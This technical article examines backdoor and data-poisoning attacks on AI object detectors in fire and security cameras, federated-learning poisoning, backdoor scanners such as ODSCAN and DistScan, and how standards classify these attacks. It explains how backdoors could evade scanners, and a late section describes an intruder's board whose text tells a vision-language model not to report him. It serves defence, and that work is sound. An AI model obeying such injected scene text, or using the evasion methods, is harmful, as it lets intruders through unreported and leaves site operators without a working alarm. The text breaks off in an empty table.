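The physical test used photographs of real traffic signs with the trigger attached. The success rate fell from 93–98% in digital tests on signs to 60–85%, depending on the detector. Some of the physical successes could be ordinary misses, because the researchers counted every sign that the detector did not find. Ordinary misses can't account for much of the result on Faster R-CNN. It missed 62% of the signs under the new attack, but only 0.5% with a backdoor from the earlier attack, which failed almost completely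 on this detector.

The study also shows that success rates for misclassification can be misleading. The original *BadDet* method made the detectors report the attacker's chosen class for over 99% of objects with the trigger. But a detector can draw two boxes around the same object, and in 45–76% of cases it also reported the true class. If one box is labelled "dog" and the other "person", the intrusion alarm still sounds. The new method reduced these correct detections to 2–3% in the same test, although the older method worked better with YOLOv5 on traffic signs.

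A backdoor in pretrained weights can survive a small amount of further training. Dunnett and colleagues continued training poisoned models with 50 or 100 clean images of traffic signs, and in most cases the attack still hid more than 40% of objects. Manufacturers that download pretrained weights would normally train with many more images, and this test doesn't show whether that would remove the backdoor.

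#### A mug anywhere in the picture

Liu and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which is that a detector may learn to react to a trigger only near where it appeared during training. With an older method, a trigger in the top left corner hid objects in 97% of attempts, but the average across all positions in the image was only 16%. An intruder can hardly keep an object in the same corner of the picture.

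The researchers photographed a mug from many angles and inserted it into the training images at varying sizes and positions. The success rate was then 98% in the corner and 91% on average over all positions. The mAP on clean images at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 72.2 to 71.1. When they poisoned 30% of the images to cause misclassification, the attack succeeded in about 80% of attempts on average over all positions.

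Although the paper presents the attack as practical, the researchers inserted the mug digitally in the tests too, and never filmed a real one next to a person. At 15 metres, a mug might cover only a few pixels, and an intruder's hand would hide part of it. The results may also apply to an easier set of images than the paper states. Liu and colleagues say they used the COCO collection, but their untampered DETR scored 53.8 on the stricter mAP, while Jayasundara and colleagues measured 42.1 on COCO for a DETR of the same size. Some of Liu and colleagues' class names, such as "Aeroplane" and "Motorbike", come from the smaller Pascal VOC collection.

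#### Whether altered labels are enough

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone can't reliably create a strong backdoor in an object detector, even if the attacker poisons as many images as possible. Zhao and colleagues seem to show the opposite, after changing labels in only 1.5% of the training images. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. An umbrella is large and always appears in the same position relative to the person, whereas the blue square was between 4 and 24 pixels wide and had to hide objects of any class. Zhao and colleagues also tested only two detectors, both from the YOLO family, in scenes with few people.

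In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, deleting boxes alone hid 97% of objects from DINO, compared with 35% from FCOS. A dishonest annotator can therefore succeed, but he needs a suitable trigger, and the manufacturer must happen to choose a vulnerable detector. Unlike an intruder who has bought the camera, he can't test the attack beforehand if he doesn't know which detector the manufacturer will use.

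### A trigger on a metal plate

Backdoors also work in models that analyse signals other than images. *SHM*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes an experiment on structural health monitoring, which uses sensors to find defects in rails, bridges and industrial equipment. The researchers attached piezoelectric sensors, which turn vibrations into electrical signals, to a metal plate. They trained a neural network to estimate the position and size of a defect from these signals, but poisoned its training so that placing an object on the plate triggered the backdoor.

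With the object in place, the network missed a real defect or classified it as harmless. The attack succeeded in over 80% of physical trials and over 90% of digital ones, and the network still worked normally on ordinary data. A physical trigger is harder to design here than for a camera, because the object and the defect both change the vibrations and their effects mix, whereas a blue square on a traffic sign leaves the rest of the sign unchanged.

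CEA-List calls this the world's first experimental demonstration of its kind. The team presented preliminary results at a workshop in Paris in September 2025 and was preparing a full paper. The announcement doesn't give the number of trials or the share of training data the researchers poisoned, so the 80% is a provisional figure from one laboratory setup.

The closest equivalents among security products are vibration sensors on fences. If a sensor uses a trained model to tell climbing from wind, poisoned training could teach the model to treat climbing as wind whenever a certain weight hangs on the fence. A multi-sensor fire detector with a trained model could have a similar weakness, triggered by an unusual combination of readings. The experiment covers neither case, but it removes one reason for assuming that only cameras are at risk. The result also matters for sites that pair a camera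 with another sensor, because a supplier who poisons both models could defeat both in one visit.

### Poisoning a model that many sites train together

Customers may not want to send footage of their premises to a manufacturer. Federated learning lets them contribute to a shared model without doing so. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, describe the process:

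1. A central server sends the current model to the participating sites.
2. Each site trains the model on its own data.
3. The sites send back their updated weights but no images.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and starts the next round.

The most common way to combine them is a weighted average:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + Σ (nₖ/n) · Δₖ

Wₜ is the shared model before the round, and Δₖ is the change proposed by site k. Site k has nₖ training images, and all sites together have n.

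An attacker who controls one site can poison its local images or alter the model weights directly before sending them to the manufacturer. The images stay on site, where the manufacturer can't inspect them, so the attacker doesn't have to make his labels look correct. If he succeeds, the next version of the model carries the backdoor to all the other sites. He may only need to be a customer, or to take over the computer of the customer with the weakest security, whereas in a conventional supply chain he would have to break into the supplier.

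Averaging the sites' updates offers some protection. Suppose 20 sites with 1,000 images each train the invented detector from earlier, and the shared model starts with a weight of 0 for the yellow square. The attacker's site proposes a weight of −8 and the others propose no change. The average is −0.4, so a person with the square still gets a score of 2.6 and a probability of 0.93, and the alarm sounds.

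However, the server relies on each site to report how many images it has. If the attacker claims 19,000, his site counts as much as the other 19 together. The weight then becomes −4, and the probability of a person with the square drops to 0.27, so the alarm does not sound. He could instead report the true number and submit a change of −160, which averages to the full −8. A server can check for such extreme updates, and robust aggregation rules limit their influence, but the attacker can respond by making smaller changes over many rounds or by controlling several sites.

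Nguyen and colleagues distinguish attacks made in a single training round from those that continue throughout training. After a single-round attack, the honest sites keep training on their own data and may gradually overwrite the backdoor. An attacker who takes part in every round can renew it, but this also gives the server more chances to detect him. Since a manufacturer may release a new version only every few months, the attacker has to make sure that the backdoor is present at release.

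### No confirmed case in these studies

None of these studies reports a poisoned fire or security product in use. The researchers poisoned their own models and tested them on public photographs, phone videos or laboratory equipment. None of the object detectors was a dedicated smoke or fire detector. Attack success rates could be higher or lower for smoke, for the same reasons as with patches.

Poisoning is harder to recognize than sabotage such as cut cables, so the lack of a reported case is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened. If a detector has been poisoned to ignore people with umbrellas and misses an intruder, the recording shows a person with an umbrella and the log contains no alert, just as after an ordinary miss. To find the cause, investigators would have to run the same version of the model on similar scenes with and without the umbrella. They would have little reason to do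 so unless they already suspected the umbrella, and an update might have replaced that version by then.

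## Defences against poisoned data and models

An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger, and adding more images of the same kind doesn't help. Each of the other checks requires access to something else, such as the training data, the weights or the model's scores.

### Records, hashes and signatures

A provenance record lists where each training image came from, who labelled it, and which data and pretrained weights went into each version of a model. It doesn't detect poisoning, but if a labelling firm turns out to be dishonest, the manufacturer can look up which products contain models trained on the firm's labels.

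Hashes, the digital fingerprints also used in signed video, reveal changes to files. Suppose a developer inspects a picture on a website and records its hash. If an attacker later swaps the picture at the same address, the hash no longer matches and the download program can reject the file. The attacker might also alter the list of hashes, so someone has to sign the list with a secret key. Publishers can sign pretrained weights in the same way, which protects developers if an intruder replaces the file on the download server.

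A signature doesn't help if the data or model was poisoned before it was signed. A dishonest annotator's labels get a valid hash, and a malicious supplier can sign a backdoored model. Separate signatures for data and weights also don't prove that the weights came from those data, because a training service could add its own images or change the loss function. The manufacturer can rule out a dishonest service by running the training itself, but any poison in the data remains.

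Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. This is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, started in 2020. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations never see the training data.

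### Looking for wrong labels and unusual images

The umbrella attack by Zhao and colleagues altered the labels of 1.5% of the training images. If a manufacturer has a second person relabel 300 randomly chosen images, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered image is 1 − 0.985³⁰⁰, or about 99%. But honest annotators also forget boxes. If they do so in 3% of images, the sample will contain about nine honest mistakes and four or five malicious ones, and the manufacturer may correct them all without suspecting an attack. To recognise the attack, someone has to group the errors by what else is in the picture and notice that several of the pictures contain umbrellas.

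Software can check every image by running a trained detector on it and listing where the detector's boxes differ from the labels. The detector should come from a different source, because one trained on the poisoned labels may omit the same boxes.

An outlier filter converts each image into a list of features and flags images that lie far from the rest or form a small cluster of their own. It assumes that poisoned images are rare and look different. That may be true of a yellow square pasted onto clothing, but the umbrella photographs were unaltered and may not stand out. The filter will also flag rare real events, such as black smoke in a collection with only a few images of it. Deleting all outliers automatically could make the detector miss black smoke even without an attacker, so a person should look at flagged images first.

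### Reconstructing the trigger

If the manufacturer has only the finished model, it can search for a trigger that would activate a backdoor. For a model that gives each image one label, the search solves this problem:

minimise over m and p: average of L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), y_t) + λ · Σ m

Here x is a clean image, f the model, y_t the label an attacker might want and L the loss. The mask m determines which pixels the pattern p replaces, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large masks. The software repeats the search for every label. If most labels require a patch of about 900 pixels but one requires only 60, that label is probably the target of a backdoor.

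This method assumes that the trigger is a small patch. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes how such searches become ineffective when the defender doesn't know the type of attack. For example, if a slight warping of the whole image triggers the backdoor, there is no patch to find.

A faster method, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it on any images. According to Reese and colleagues, it works best on smaller models when the defender can compare the model with others known to be clean or backdoored. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Reese and colleagues describe trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, although it needs much more computation.

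### Why many boxes cause problems

For object detectors, the search must cover which boxes the trigger affects as well as what it looks like. An image of 300 by 300 pixels contains about two billion possible boxes. The detector SSD evaluates 8,732 candidates in such an image, and typically only about eight remain in the final result. The filter that removes the others also interrupts the gradient. If it discards every box with a score below 0.05, raising a discarded box's score from 0.01 to 0.04 doesn't change the output, so the search gets no signal that it is getting closer.

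Shen, Cheng and colleagues add in *Django* that earlier methods assume the trigger affects every object equally, although the effect can vary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* that attackers have more options against a detector than against a classifier, because separate parts of a detector determine class and position.

Clean detectors also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them "natural" Trojans and trace them to shortcuts in the training data, such as cows always appearing on grass. A search for backdoors may find a patch that exploits such a shortcut and wrongly flag it as an attack.

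### How ODSCAN narrows the search

Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN*, adapted trigger reconstruction to object detectors. Their software needs the model's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class. It works in four steps:

1. It places random patches on or near objects and records which wrong classes gain the most. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs of original and wrong class, with "background" counted as a class so that the search covers hidden and invented objects.
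2. For each pair, it optimises a patch against the candidate boxes before the filter, where the gradient is intact. It gradually concentrates on the boxes that respond most.
3. It restricts the patch to simple polygons, because some backdoors react only to a precise shape.
4. It reports a backdoor if the patch works in at least 60% of images and gives the wrong class an average confidence of at least 0.8.

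On models from the TrojAI competitions, ODSCAN found 95% of the backdoored detectors and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. It found 44 of 47 backdoors that hide objects, the kind most useful to an intruder. Four older methods, adapted from image classifiers, were right in only 56–62% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. ODSCAN took seven minutes per model on average, while three of the older methods took about 50 hours.

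A false positive rate of 6% is high if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor. At these rates, scanning all 1,000 would flag about 60 models, of which only one would be backdoored. A manufacturer choosing between several free models can tolerate these false alarms, since it can take another model, but a flag is weak evidence for accusing a supplier.

The search also depends on a good guess about the trigger's size. In one test, ODSCAN found 11 of 12 backdoored models when it searched for patches within a square 6% as wide as the image, but only 3 when the square was 25% as wide. Most of the real triggers were 5–10% as wide as the image.

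ODSCAN detected 39 of 40 models with backdoors triggered by two ordinary objects appearing together, which resemble the umbrella attack. However, those backdoors made the model misclassify an object or report one that wasn't there, and none made it miss a person.

### Checking predictions before the boxes are merged

In August 2026, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* introduced DistScan, which detects backdoors without looking for a trigger. A detector produces many overlapping boxes for the same object, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps only the best one. DistScan counts how often each class occurs among the boxes before this step. In a clean model, each class's share of the boxes roughly matches its share of the training data. Poisoned training shifts these shares, even on images without a trigger.

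To measure the shift, DistScan uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ Q · ln(Q/M) + ½ Σ R · ln(R/M), with M = (Q + R)/2

Q is the distribution of classes in the model's predictions, and R is the distribution in the training data. In an invented example, the training data contain 60% people, 30% vehicles and 10% dogs. A clean model predicts 58%, 31% and 11%, which gives a D of about 0.0002. A model poisoned to hide people predicts 45%, 40% and 15%, which gives a D of about 0.011. With a limit of 0.005, the software would flag only the second model.

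The researchers trained 288 detectors, half YOLOv5 and half Faster R-CNN. Of these, 72 were clean and 216 had backdoors that affect the whole scene. The table shows how many backdoored models DistScan and two earlier methods found. One of the earlier methods, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), checks for contradictions between the stage of a detector that proposes regions and the stage that classifies them. It works only on detectors with these two stages, so it can't be used on YOLOv5.

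| Effect of the backdoor | DistScan | Contradictions between stages | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides objects | 70 of 72 | 24 of 36 | 0 of 72 |
| Invents objects | 68 of 72 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 72 |
| Gives all objects one class | 66 of 72 | 31 of 36 | 0 of 72 |

In 11 of 12 comparisons, DistScan flagged no clean models, and in the other it flagged one of 18. However, the researchers chose the limit for D that gave the best accuracy on the same models they were testing. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but a manufacturer who has to choose the limit in advance will probably get worse results. They also kept only backdoors that worked almost perfectly, and a weaker backdoor may shift the class shares less.

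A further test on 360 models included backdoors that affect single objects. DistScan reached an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

ODSCAN's developers, Cheng and colleagues, reported that it found 29 of 30 models with a backdoor that gives all objects one class, but the later team reported that it found 0 of 72. The later team attributes the failure to ODSCAN's assumptions about single-coloured triggers and specific pairs of classes. The two studies also used different triggers and training data. Each team reported better results for its own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

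DistScan needs only the boxes before merging, each class's share of the training data and a modest number of clean images, with no further training or access to the weights. For Faster R-CNN, 200 to 800 cropped pictures of single objects were enough. But the settings affect its accuracy. DistScan ignores boxes with scores below 0.0005, and raising this cut-off to 0.001 reduced its accuracy on Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO from 95% to 68%.

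DistScan suits general surveillance models with many classes much better than dedicated fire detectors. If a model has only one class, "smoke", that class always accounts for 100% of the predictions and D is always zero. With two classes, "smoke" and "flame", a backdoor that suppresses both equally would leave their shares of the predictions unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues use a different kind of check, which runs while the detector is in use. They alter the foreground and background of each image and measure how much the confidence scores vary. According to Dunnett and colleagues, this works because objects with a trigger keep unusually stable scores when the background changes. The method needs only the detector's outputs, but it has to run the detector several times per image, which is difficult on a camera with 40 milliseconds available.

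### When the attacker knows the scanner

An attacker who trains the model can run the scanner and keep adjusting the backdoor until the model passes. Cheng and colleagues tested one version of this strategy, a backdoor that gives the wrong class only moderate confidence. At target confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.51, the triggers that ODSCAN reconstructed reached only 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50.

The team counts this as a success because the same search on a clean model reached only 0.002. But all three values are below ODSCAN's usual limit of 0.8, so the models would have passed as clean. A lower limit would catch them but would probably also flag more clean models, since patches that exploited natural weaknesses reached an average confidence of about 0.8 in another of the team's tests.

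An attacker could try to evade DistScan by adding D to the training loss as a penalty, so that the model learns the backdoor while keeping its class shares normal. The main experiments don't include such an attack. If the buyer relies on a malicious supplier for the class shares of the training data, the supplier can simply report shares that match the backdoored model's predictions. DistScan is therefore more trustworthy when the manufacturer collected the data itself and outsourced only the training.

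### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning removes parts of a network that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor is there. The invented detector from the previous section calculated the score s = 6a − 8t − 3, where a stands for the shape of a person and t for the yellow square. On clean images t is always 0, so pruning would delete the t term, and a person with the square would again get a score of 3 and set off the alarm. In a real network, the same units may respond to both the trigger and ordinary objects, in which case pruning can't remove the backdoor without making the detector less accurate.

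Dunnett and colleagues didn't test pruning against their backdoors, because existing pruning methods target convolutional classifiers and are hard to transfer to object detectors, especially transformer-based ones.

Fine-tuning continues the training on clean images to try to remove the backdoor. The invented detector shows why this can fail. Training changes the weight of t in proportion to (P − y) · t, where P is the predicted probability of a person and y is 1 if a person is present and 0 if not. Since t is 0 in every clean image, its weight stays at −8. Features in real models overlap, so fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor somewhat, but most of the backdoors that Dunnett and colleagues planted survived. A variant that searches for weights whose loss stays low under small changes didn't solve the problem either.

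Fine-tuning works better if the manufacturer reconstructs the trigger first. Cheng and colleagues added reconstructed triggers to clean images, kept the correct boxes and fine-tuned the models on these images. In the invented detector, t would be 1 in some of the images, so training could correct its weight. The attack success rate fell to almost zero for three kinds of backdoor, while ordinary fine-tuning stopped only one of them. Cheng and colleagues didn't test backdoors that make objects disappear.

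Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem, because nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean. A manufacturer that finds a backdoor in downloaded weights should therefore discard them and retrain from a different source, if it can afford to.

### Combining updates from many sites

In federated learning, the manufacturer sees only the updates that sites send, so it has to limit the damage from poisoned updates when it combines them. Suppose nine honest sites propose changing a weight by +1 and an attacker proposes −21. The mean is (9 − 21)/10 = −1.2, so one site has reversed the direction of the update. The median, the middle value after sorting, is still +1, and would be even if the attacker sent −2,100. An unweighted median also ignores how many images each site claims to have, so an attacker can't gain influence by overstating that number.

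The median stops helping once attackers control half of the sites. With four attackers among ten sites, the median is still +1. With five, the two middle values are −21 and +1, so the median is −10, and with six it is −21. If anyone can join by buying a camera and opening an account, an attacker may be able to register enough sites to control half.

Far fewer attackers are enough if honest sites differ widely, as a foggy harbour and a heated warehouse might. Suppose seven honest sites send −2, −1, 0, +1, +2, +3 and +4, with a median of +1. If three attackers each send −2, the median of all ten becomes −0.5. The attackers have reversed the direction of the update without sending a value more extreme than those from honest sites. If all seven honest sites had sent +1, the median would have stayed at +1 despite the three attackers.

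Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, report that defences that look for suspicious updates face the same difficulty, because ordinary differences between sites resemble attacks. They also note that participants in a wireless network may overhear each other's updates and use them to disguise their own, so encrypting updates helps protect the model as well as privacy.

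A median can also suppress useful knowledge. If only one of the ten sites has ever recorded black smoke, its legitimate update may look as unusual as an attacker's and have as little effect. The manufacturer could ask that site for permission to use the footage in central training, but federated learning was meant to avoid such transfers.

### Updates, rollback and retained test data

Each new version of a model is another opportunity for an attacker, so cameras should install only updates with a valid signature. If two people must approve each release with separate keys, one dishonest employee can't send out a poisoned model. The manufacturer can also send an update to a few sites first and run the old and new versions side by side.

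Comparing a new version of a detector with the old one requires clean test data that the suppliers of training data and labels can't alter. The comparison should cover individual events as well as averages, because if the new version finds 20 fires that the old one missed but misses 20 that the old one found, the detection rate is unchanged. If all 20 new misses show black smoke, something has gone wrong in training, by accident or intent.

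Rollback returns a camera to an earlier version of its model. This is a quick fix if the latest update introduced the problem, but not if the poison came with pretrained weights that the manufacturer has used for years. The provenance record shows how far back the rollback must go. Attackers can misuse rollback to reinstall a version with a known weakness, so the camera should accept only earlier versions that the manufacturer still approves. Withdrawn versions belong in an archive, because investigators may need them to find out why a detector missed an intruder.

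### What a buyer can check

A company that buys a finished camera usually gets no access to the model's weights, its training data or its unmerged detection boxes. This rules out ODSCAN and DistScan, and the method by Zhang and colleagues works only if the product reveals its confidence scores. The buyer can check that the software carries the manufacturer's signature and that the installed version is the one a laboratory tested. Both checks protect against tampering after release, but not if the manufacturer unknowingly signed a poisoned model.

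The buyer can also ask where the pretrained weights came from, who labelled the images, which scanner the manufacturer used and how often that scanner flags clean models. A supplier that can't name the source of its pretrained weights probably hasn't checked them. A contract can require advance notice of updates, an archive of old versions and access to the model for an independent laboratory.

Staff can repeat the test crossings with objects people normally carry or wear on site, such as umbrellas, helmets, high-visibility jackets and parcels. If the detector misses someone with an umbrella far more often than someone with a similarly large parcel, the manufacturer should investigate, even if the cause is a natural weakness. This test covers only the objects staff think of. If the trigger is something they didn't try, a second detector from a different manufacturer, or a sensor without a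 trained model, can still raise the alarm, provided the site's rules let either device raise it alone.

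## Where the three categories overlap, what they omit, and how standards use them

Several attacks in the earlier sections fit two of Daoudi's categories, and some fit none. The boundaries are easier to see if we write the path to an alarm as a chain of steps:

alarm = g(f_θ(s(w)))

Here w is the scene, s is the sensor with its preprocessing, f is the model with weights θ, and g is the site's rules. An adversarial attack adds a perturbation r to the sensor's processed output, so the model receives s(w) + r. A physical attack adds an object o to the scene, so the model receives s(w + o). Data poisoning changes the model's weights from θ to θ′.

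Every physical attack has the same effect as adding the perturbation r = s(w + o) − s(w) to the image, where r is the difference the object makes. The reverse isn't true, because nobody can print an object that shifts each pixel by two brightness steps in a prescribed direction. A physical attack is therefore an adversarial attack with a restricted choice of perturbations. The model fails in the same way in both categories, which differ only in what the attacker can access.

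Poisoning differs in timing, but the categories can still combine:

| Case | What the attacker changes | Daoudi's category |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder in a patterned jacket | Scene | Physical attack |
| Perturbation added on the server | Numbers between sensor and model | Adversarial attack |
| Backdoor activated by an umbrella | Weights, later the scene | Poisoning and physical attack |
| Orange jackets in front of a camera that keeps learning | Scene, and through it the weights | Poisoning by means of objects |
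| Old footage played into the stream | Numbers between sensor and model | None |
| Paint on the lens | Sensor | None |
| Radio interference with a smoke sensor | Sensor | None |
| Raised alarm threshold | Site's rules | None |

Paint on the lens blocks the camera's view but doesn't cause a model error, because a black image shows nobody to detect. A transparent sticker on the lens with a calculated pattern would make the model misread a picture that still looks almost normal.

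A simple test for doubtful cases is to imagine the same product with hand-written rules instead of a trained model. Paint, interference and old footage would work just as well against that version, so they don't exploit weaknesses specific to AI, although a site still has to defend against them.

### What a separate physical category is good for

Researchers have good reason to group adversarial and physical attacks together, since they use the same gradients to design both. Installers and testers benefit more from separating them, because different people prevent each one. The network operator can stop an adversarial attack with signed video, but that doesn't stop a physical attack such as a patterned jacket. Protection against the jacket depends on the installer's choice of camera positions, lighting and second sensors.

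A manufacturer can measure resistance to perturbations with stored images and a copy of the model, but testing a physical attack requires making the object and putting it in front of the camera at realistic distances. A manufacturer that has run only the first test may truthfully call its product robust against adversarial attacks without knowing how it handles a printed pattern.

Separating the three categories does harm if a company gives each one to a different department and nobody checks for attacks that combine them. With the umbrella backdoor, the people who check the training data see ordinary photographs with a few missing labels, and the people who test the installed camera see a detector that works well when no umbrella is in view.

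### How other classifications sort the same attacks

Three later documents cover similar material: the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), and prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The report from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, replaced a 2020 edition. CEN-CENELEC published the draft standard for comment in May 2026 under the title *Artificial intelligence*.

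| | Daoudi | Vassilev and colleagues | ETSI | CEN-CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image data | Adversarial attack | Evasion | Input attack | Adversarial attack or model evasion |
| Object in the scene | Physical attack | Evasion | Input attack | No separate class |
| Altered training data | Poisoning | Data poisoning, with subtypes | Poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Altered model | Poisoning | Model poisoning | Poisoning | Model poisoning |
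| Backdoor | Poisoning | Backdoor poisoning | Separate type | Possible result of model poisoning |
| Copying the model | – | Privacy compromise | Reverse engineering | Confidentiality attack |
| Instructions hidden in the input | – | Indirect prompt injection | – | Indirect prompt injection |

None of the three has a separate physical category. ETSI's examples of an input attack are a few changed pixels and a slightly altered traffic sign. Vassilev and colleagues likewise list perturbed images alongside glasses that caused a system to misidentify the people wearing them. They sort attacks by other properties, including the stage of the model's life and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. This handles overlaps better than three categories do, because an attack gets a value for each property. It is also harder to remember, which matters in a talk to fire safety engineers.

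ETSI classifies backdoors as a separate type because the attacker has to act twice, once during training and once when the product is in use. Ordinary poisoning needs only the first step, and evasion needs only the second. Of the four schemes, ETSI's has the clearest solution to the umbrella problem. It also means that a tester cannot rely on a data check or a site test alone.

The draft CEN-CENELEC standard has a gap that a separate physical category would have made visible. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation", and its only example is artificial noise. Camouflage that covers the whole body is hardly a small perturbation. The standard's much wider definition of model evasion does include such camouflage, as does its definition of input data, which covers anything the system acquires directly. But the contents list includes a step for identifying the relevant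 attacks before testing, and a manufacturer that reads the definitions narrowly could choose faint noise and never test a printed pattern.

The same terms also mean different things in different documents. ETSI uses "model poisoning" to mean replacing the whole deployed model, whereas CEN-CENELEC's use of the term includes tampering with weights, training processes and pretrained components. The Spanish AI supervisory authority, AESIA (2025), associates it mainly with updates and federated learning. AESIA's guide to the cybersecurity rules of the EU's AI Act also uses "adversarial attacks" as a general term that includes poisoning and even attempts to overload a system. A buyer who asks a supplier about protection against adversarial attacks should therefore describe the attack.

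### Stealing the model or its data

Daoudi's categories all concern wrong alarms, so they leave out attacks on secrets. The most relevant is model theft. An attacker who can't read the model out of a purchased camera can show it many images xᵢ, record its answers f(xᵢ), and train his own model h to give the same answers:

minimise over φ: Σ L(h(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))

This is ordinary training of the weights φ, with the camera supplying the labels. The copy only has to be similar enough for attacks calculated on h to transfer to f. A camera that displays boxes and scores reveals far more per image than one that only closes an alarm contact, because the second kind gives only a yes-or-no answer for each image.

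AESIA also describes side-channel attacks, which infer a model's details from a device's power consumption, response times or electromagnetic emissions. These are more plausible for cameras than for cloud services, since anyone who buys a camera can open it and attach instruments. Model theft doesn't cause a missed detection by itself, which may be why a list of alarm failures omits it. But it affects all of a manufacturer's other risk estimates, because it determines how much the attacker knows.

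Other attacks extract private information about the training data. Membership inference reveals whether a particular image was used for training, and model inversion reconstructs information about the data. Footage from customers' premises and the faces used to train a recognition system are sensitive, more so than photographs of burning pallets.

One such attack overlaps with poisoning. ETSI notes that an attacker can hide training data in unused bits of a model's weights. If a model has 3 million weights and four bits of each make no noticeable difference to its output, those bits can hold 1.5 megabytes, enough for several compressed photographs. A dishonest training service could smuggle out footage this way inside a detector that works normally. The detector would pass accuracy tests, and it would also pass a backdoor scan because it has no trigger.

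### Ordinary intrusion and overload

An intruder who has the administrator's password can swap the model file or raise the alarm threshold. Only swapping the model counts as poisoning, although the intruder uses the same password and the alarm fails either way. Daoudi described poisoning as a more traditional intrusion into information systems, and ETSI compares replacing a deployed model to a conventional cyber-attack. For a site, the distinction is mainly useful after an attack, when investigators need to know whether to inspect the settings or the model.

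CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. This division is sensible, but a product could satisfy the draft and still ship with a default password. The draft does define one attack that borders on conventional cybersecurity, in which a model file carries malicious code that runs when a program loads the file. A developer who downloads pretrained weights could infect the company's computers this way without changing the detector's behaviour.

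Some attacks only slow a model down. Vassilev and colleagues list these as energy-latency attacks, and AESIA describes similar ones under denial of service. If a camera has 40 milliseconds to analyse each image and a pattern in the scene makes each analysis take 80, it would analyse only every second image. The detector might give a correct answer every time and still raise the alarm late, and an accuracy score would not reflect the delay.

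### Instructions written in the scene

The omission that has grown most in importance since 2021 concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. An operator can instruct such a model to "report anyone who climbs the fence" instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. The model can also read signs in the image, which is useful when a sign says "no entry". But the same model processes both the text in the scene and the operator's instruction, and nothing guarantees that it follows only the operator's instruction.

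An intruder could exploit this by carrying a board that says he is an authorised maintenance worker and that the system should not report him. He doesn't need gradients, a copy of the model or special printing. CEN-CENELEC call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, meaning that the attacker places instructions in data that the system later processes. Their examples are documents, web content and retrieved information, but a camera image also fits the definition.

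This attack takes a physical route, but the explanation in the earlier sections doesn't apply to it. A patterned jacket works because the model fails to recognise a person. Here the model may recognise the person and read the board correctly, but it wrongly treats the text as an order. Defences against patches are therefore of little use. A masking defence, for example, looks for unnatural patterns, and black letters on white cardboard are quite natural.

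The attack can also continue to have an effect after the intruder has left. Suppose the software stores a written description of each event and uses these descriptions to assess the next one. If a description repeats the text on the board, the instruction could still influence later assessments. CEN-CENELEC count tampering with data that a system retrieves during operation as data poisoning, so by their definition the same board could be prompt injection when the system first processes it and data poisoning when the system later retrieves the description. Timing, which separates Daoudi's third category from the others, therefore no longer distinguishes them in this case.

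The damage a board can do depends on what the vision-language model controls. If an ordinary object detector raises the alarm and the model only describes the event for the operator, the board can falsify the description but not suppress the alarm. If the site uses the model to dismiss false alarms, which is attractive because there are so many, the board may cause it to dismiss a real one. It is safer to let the model add alarms or reorder them on the screen, and to leave dismissal to a person.

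A large board also hides part of the body, so a site test would need several comparisons. Staff could cross the yard empty-handed, with a blank board, with a board showing unrelated text of the same length, and with a board showing the instruction. Only a difference between the last two would show that the meaning of the words matters. The attack is easy to recognise on the recording, unlike most of the others in the preceding sections.

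### Which products EU law treats as high-risk

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. CEN-CENELEC wrote the draft standard to support paragraph 5 of that article. The standard's scope includes measures against poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but only "where appropriate".

Whether a fire or security product has to meet these requirements depends more on where it is used and which other laws apply to it than on how it works. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two conditions for AI in regulated products. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require assessment by an outside body, or an equivalent level of scrutiny.

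A smoke camera easily counts as a safety component, since it is meant to detect danger to people and property. A system with another purpose can also count if its failure would endanger them, and the European Commission expressly counts false negatives and false positives as possible failures. But the list of laws is exhaustive, and while it includes those on machinery, lifts, radio equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, it omits the law on construction products, which covers fire detectors installed in buildings. A wireless camera falls under the radio equipment law, but for safety that law lets manufacturers assess the product themselves, so this route probably doesn't make the camera high-risk either.

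The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure. Recital 55 of the Act gives fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component of such infrastructure. The European Commission repeats the example in its draft guidance and adds that none of the Act's exceptions apply to such a system.

| Product | Probable status | Reason |
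|---|---|---|
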